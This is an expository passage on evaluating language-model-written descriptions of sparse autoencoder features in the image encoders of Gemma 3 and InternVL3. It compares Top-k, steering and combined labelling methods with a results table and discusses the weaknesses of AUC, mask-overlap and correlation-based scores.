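SAE features provide another comparison between generated images and photographs. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe features of the image encoders in Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that take both images and text. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on ImageNet and compared three labelling methods:

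- Top-k gives the language model the five photographs that activate the feature most, with the active regions marked, and asks what they have in common.
- Steering gives it a blank white image. While the encoder processes the image, the method adds the feature's direction to the encoder's activations and asks the language model what it sees.
- Steering-informed Top-k does both, adding the direction while the encoder processes the five photographs.

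Ferrando and colleagues score every description in four ways. The first two scores are the feature's mean activation on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and an AUC for those images against random ImageNet test photographs. The other two use the five test photographs that activate the feature most. Mask overlap is the IoU between the region that the description names, as marked by a segmentation model, and the patches where the feature is active. CLIP similarity compares the description with the active region.

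There are also two ways to mark the active regions for the language model. The "masks" method hides the rest of the photograph, and the "heat maps" method colours the active patches but leaves the whole photograph visible. These are the results for the middle layer.

| Encoder and method | AUC | Mean activation | Mask overlap | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Steering | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.186 |
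| Gemma 3, Top-k, masks | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.211 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, Top-k, heat maps | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3, combined, masks | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3, combined, heat maps | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.203 | 0.189 |
| InternVL3, Steering | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.220 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3, Top-k, masks | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, Top-k, heat maps | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
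| InternVL3, combined, masks | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.228 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, combined, heat maps | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.203 | 0.191 |

Adding steering to Top-k improves scores on all four measures with either kind of marking, apart from one tie in CLIP similarity. On every measure, descriptions from steering with random directions score much worse, and descriptions from larger language models score better.

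The size of the improvement varies widely between metrics. On Gemma 3 with masks, adding steering raises the mean activation by 40% but mask overlap and CLIP similarity by only about 2%. CLIP similarity ranges only from 0.186 to 0.199 across the whole table, so a small difference in it could still reflect a real improvement.

Whether heat maps or masks do better depends on the measure. On Gemma 3, heat maps do better than masks on both generated-image scores but worse on both photograph scores. On InternVL3, heat maps have a slightly higher AUC, but masks do better on the other three measures. Steering alone has the lowest AUC on both encoders, but its mask overlap is higher than that of either method with heat maps.

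Ferrando and colleagues explain at least some of this. They examined the 300 features with the largest difference in mask overlap between Steering and Top-k. On each encoder, Top-k with heat maps named an animal for 125 of these features when the feature actually responds to the background. With masks, this happened for 23 features on Gemma 3 and 19 on InternVL3. These rates would be lower in a random sample, since the 300 features were selected for their large gaps. In one example, Top-k returned "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the combined method returned "Flowering tree branch".

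Tests with generated images can easily miss this mistake. A text-to-image model asked for a bird on a branch amid blossoms will also draw the branch, which will activate the feature. The description can therefore get a high AUC even though it is mostly about the wrong object. Mask overlap exposes the mistake because the bird covers patches where the feature is inactive. Heat maps may lead to better scores on generated images partly because they encourage descriptions of whole scenes, which include the right background as well as the wrong object.

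Mask overlap can also miss errors in a description, even though it uses IoU. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's results for IoU apply to a whole set of photographs, but Ferrando and colleagues compute it only within each feature's top five images. If a feature responds to grass only when an animal is nearby, the description "grass" would still get a high mask overlap, because the feature would be active on the grass in all five photographs. The AUC on generated images would be more likely to reveal that the description is too broad.

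A related problem affects a newer score for SAE features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted this score from work on language models. A captioning model describes each patch of a photograph, and a language model uses the captions and activations from five top images to write a description of the feature. A language model then predicts the activations on ten further photographs from their captions and the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

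Chiaburu and colleagues checked this score in a user study. They found that it did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity, and that those measures did not correlate with one another. Those measures assess the SAE rather than a description, so the lack of correlation doesn't show how the new score would compare with CoSy's.

The choice of the ten photographs, five top images and five random ones, is a reason for caution. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests a similar correlation on 25 top images and 25 random ones. In the extra labels test, this score falls for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% when the correlation covers all the photographs. With so few ordinary images, the sample rarely includes the cats and horses that would count against a description such as "animal". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that researchers can oversample top images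 without this bias if they weight the results to correct for the sampling.
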